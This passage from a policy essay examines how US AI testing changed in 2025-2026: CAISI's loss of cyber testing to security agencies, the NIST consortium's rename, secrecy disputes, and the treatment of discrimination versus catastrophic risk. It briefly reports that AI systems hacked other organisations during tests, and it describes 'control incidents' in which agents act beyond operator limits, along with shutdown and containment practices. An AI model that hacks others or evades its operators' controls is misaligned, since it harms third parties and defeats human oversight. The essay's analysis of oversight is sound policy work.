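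The political result has some value, because a student who gets a false answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre is harmed, and buyers should know about it. But it is not evidence about discrimination, since the test did not compare how the models treated different groups of people. Such testing has also not become a regular part of the centre's work. None of the nine benchmarks in the May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro tested political narratives.

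### The centre loses control of dangerous-capability testing

People who cared mainly about catastrophic risk could have found the 2025 changes tolerable. The government had dropped the word "safety" but kept a testing centre with a clear mandate on cyber, biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 the centre began to lose control of that work too.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. It also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the centre's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had continued, with terms renegotiated to match the Action Plan, according to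 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

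The order gave NIST a minor role. The three bodies had to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they designed the process. The NSA's director then decides whether a particular model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting four other offices or departments, none of which is NIST or the Commerce Department. So NIST, which wrote the government's guidance on testing models, has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set or which models cross it.

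The order was also narrow, covering only hacking and cyber defence. It did not call for tests for discrimination, loss of control or help with biological weapons.

A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The centre could still evaluate models and share results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. The White House did not confirm or deny the pause, and a spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

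### What happened after the reported pause

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and supported the aims of the order. He argued that public findings help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks later, on 17 July, and its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both came out before the order's 60 days ended. Either the pause was shorter than the *Journal*'s sources expected, or it never applied to Chinese models. Budd's letter may have helped, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

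The July and September assessments were all of Chinese models, and the July report included American models only for comparison. This choice suggests what the administration was willing to make public. Readers still depend largely on the developer of the newest American model to learn how dangerous it is.

The classified side remains largely secret. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the voluntary testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for the framework, received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

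Responsibility shifted again in the autumn, when the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders form their own organisation to set safety and security standards. If they do, companies would write the kind of standards that NIST was founded to develop in public. Reuters reported in October that officials from the centre were to move to the White House.

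Yet the centre has published more since then, on a wider range of dangers. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The practices cover monitoring agents, shutting them down, checking that the containment holds before restarting them, and telling the government and the public about incidents. The draft guidance on uplift followed in November.

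Loss of control, which is missing from the centre's list of duties, had therefore returned to its published work, most likely because it had started to happen on a small scale. During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked other organisations during tests (Taylor 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Discrimination has a much longer documented record but has not had the same effect on the agenda.

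### The renamed consortium

NIST reorganised its partnerships at about the same time. On 29 May 2026 it renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and announced that the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST lists six task groups:

- early drafts of international standards on AI testing
- methods for annotating risks, for use in the ARIA programme
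- gaps in the science of evaluation
- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)
- templates for documenting data, models and tests
- chemical and biological security

BENGAL is the only group with "bias" in its name. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and wants it to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts. The group lists misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack as problems, but not unequal treatment of people. It includes misinformation even though the White House wants that word removed from the AI RMF.

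Catastrophic risk did better, since NIST revived a chemical and biological security group from the old consortium. The groups on evaluation methods, annotation and documentation could address both harms, so a member interested in fairness still has relevant groups to join. NIST was accepting qualified new members first come, first served, which favours organisations with staff who watch for such notices. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

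Outsiders may never learn which groups achieve anything. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since setting it up. Without those records, outsiders also can't tell how much work on fairness the old consortium did before NIST removed the word.

### The argument over secrecy

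The administration justifies moving cyber tests to the security agencies by saying that advanced models have created new dangers that many agencies must deal with together. There is a good case for classifying part of the work, because published results would show an enemy which attacks the government cannot detect. The NSA also has its own hackers and secret knowledge of foreign ones, which a unit with $10 million a year could not match.

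Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes the point about adversaries but objects to who controls the process. An intelligence agency now sets the standard, applies it, and helps choose which companies get early access to the strongest models. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. She also criticises the order for leaving out privacy, civil liberties and public safety, and doubts that foreign governments will trust a certificate from the NSA.

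Other critics make a technical case for openness. Taylor, who set up the centre and now runs an AI company, argues for public, standardised tests because models are improving faster than anyone's ability to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's results on "institutional faith" instead of on evidence others can verify.

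The two sides are partly talking about different things. The government could keep the attack tasks secret and still publish the threshold and the list of models tested, which would address most of Hickok's complaint about consistency.

### Did catastrophic risk push discrimination out?

The main decisions do not fit the pattern we would expect if growing work on catastrophic risk had crowded out work on discrimination. In that case, work on catastrophic risk should have been gaining money or authority while work on discrimination lost them.

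| Date | Decision | Discrimination | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | End of Order 14110 | Lost its presidential mandate | Lost its presidential mandate |
| March 2025 | New research agreements | Lost "AI fairness" | Lost "AI safety" |
| April 2025 | Order on disparate impact | Lost federal enforcers' support | No direct effect |
| June 2025 | CAISI's new duties | Left out | Kept weapons and cyber, lost loss of control |
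| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | References to equity to go | More testing for the centre |
| June 2026 | Order 14409 | Left out | Cyber benchmark moved to other agencies |

Both kinds of work lost out in the first two decisions. The April order covered schools, lenders and employers as well as AI, and on his first day Trump had also ordered every federal agency to close its diversity programmes, including agencies that had never tested an AI model. The administration would have done all this even if there had been no AI safety researchers in Washington, so the decisions can be explained without supposing that work on catastrophic risks crowded out work on discrimination.

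The cap on the centre's budget did not rise between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, so there was little growth to fund with money from discrimination work. Like the other evidence, this points to a separate political decision about civil rights that applied beyond NIST.

However, the July 2025 row does look like a trade, and the 2027 budget request, in which all the new AI money is for the centre, could still lead to crowding out. Having a security unit may also have made it easier for ministers to drop fairness while saying that they still tested AI. Britain's technology secretary did roughly that in a single announcement in February 2025. Nobody has produced a document showing the same reasoning in Washington.

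NIST's work on discrimination also continued. The face recognition team kept publishing error rates by sex, age and region of birth through 2025 and 2026. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, updated the day after the "super intelligence" order, still lists trustworthiness first among its aims. NIST's main loss was the prospect of new work. It no longer had the request to partners, the enforcement agencies' demand for tests, or political protection for a scientist who wanted to start a programme on hiring.

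The losses of 2026 also suggest that the two constituencies were less at odds than they had thought. Giving up fairness did not protect the testing of dangerous models. Both had relied on the goodwill of whoever held office, and both would benefit from rules that don't depend on it.

### Duties in law

A legal duty is in theory the strongest protection, because a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. But officials can carry out the duty slowly, with little funding, or under a new interpretation, as the two meanings of "bias" show.

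A better duty would specify what NIST must measure. NIST could satisfy a duty to "test for bias" by testing for Chinese propaganda, but it would be much harder to comply that way if NIST had to publish error rates and selection rates by race, sex, age and disability. Similarly, the broad term "national security" allowed the administration to leave out loss of control in 2025. A duty to test whether models can evade their operators' controls would have prevented this.

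The new terminology is another reason to be precise. Stanciuc reports that in late September Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". If agencies adopted a definition that covered only the most advanced models, programmes with "SI" in their titles might no longer cover ordinary hiring tools. The definition of AI in the 2020 Act would still stay the same until Congress changed it.

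### Open procedure

NIST says it developed the AI RMF over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, and it posted the comments it received. This kind of procedure protects an agenda mainly by leaving a record. If NIST deletes a passage that dozens of commenters supported, anyone can compare the versions and ask why.

The procedure may also slow a change down. The framework's wording is still unchanged more than a year after the instruction to revise it, though a staff shortage could explain that equally well. Slowness is not always an advantage, because guidance on dangerous models that took 18 months to write would describe models that developers had already replaced.

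The larger weakness is that consultation covers documents and little else. NIST rewrote the consortium's agreements, and officials removed a director, took down a web page and reportedly stopped a series of reports, all without asking for comments. When there is a comment period, NIST must read the comments but need not follow them. *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a report that NIST (2026) announced in November, drew on more than 400 participants. Its subject included harms from malfunction, which could cover a biased benefits system, but the future work it lists is nearly all about cyber security and model developers.

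### Guaranteed publication

A duty to publish is the protection that would have made the most difference in 2026. Such a rule could give the agency 60 days after a test ends to release the method, sample size and results. The agency could withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would have to list each withheld report with its date and the reason, and send the full text to the relevant committees of Congress.

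Under that rule, both the June pause and NIST's silence about the 139 attacks that researchers found in Arlington in 2024 would have been either illegal or visible. A milder version already works for face recognition, where developers, journalists and civil rights lawyers would notice if the figures for Black women disappeared one month. Joint reports help for a similar reason. An American official could not easily have suppressed the Kimi K3 assessment once UK AISI had put its name to it.

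Publishing results could disrupt the tests that depend on developers' cooperation. Companies let the centre examine unreleased models voluntarily, and they might stop if they expected bad results to appear in the newspapers. Computer security researchers usually give the maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and the centre could do the same. Tests for discrimination seldom need any delay, because keeping the results private does not help applicants whom a tool has marked down.

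A precise legal duty works well with a publication rule, because NIST then has to run the test and the public can see whether it did. Neither helps much unless Congress provides the money every year.

### What Congress might protect

The bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would establish the centre in law, so a commerce secretary could not abolish it by announcement. The bill would not by itself bring back the cyber benchmark from the NSA or guarantee that the centre can publish, and a law about the centre would not help the tests that ITL runs.

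Civil rights groups have reason to read such bills closely. The Future of AI Innovation Act was a bipartisan 2024 Senate bill to establish AISI in law. In committee, senators adopted an amendment from Ted Cruz against federal policies that call for designing AI systems to prevent disparate impacts or for assessing those impacts. The bill never became law, but it has a 2026 successor of the same name. Had the 2024 bill passed with that amendment, the same statute would have protected the testing of dangerous models and restricted work on discrimination, and the next president could not have reversed either by executive order.
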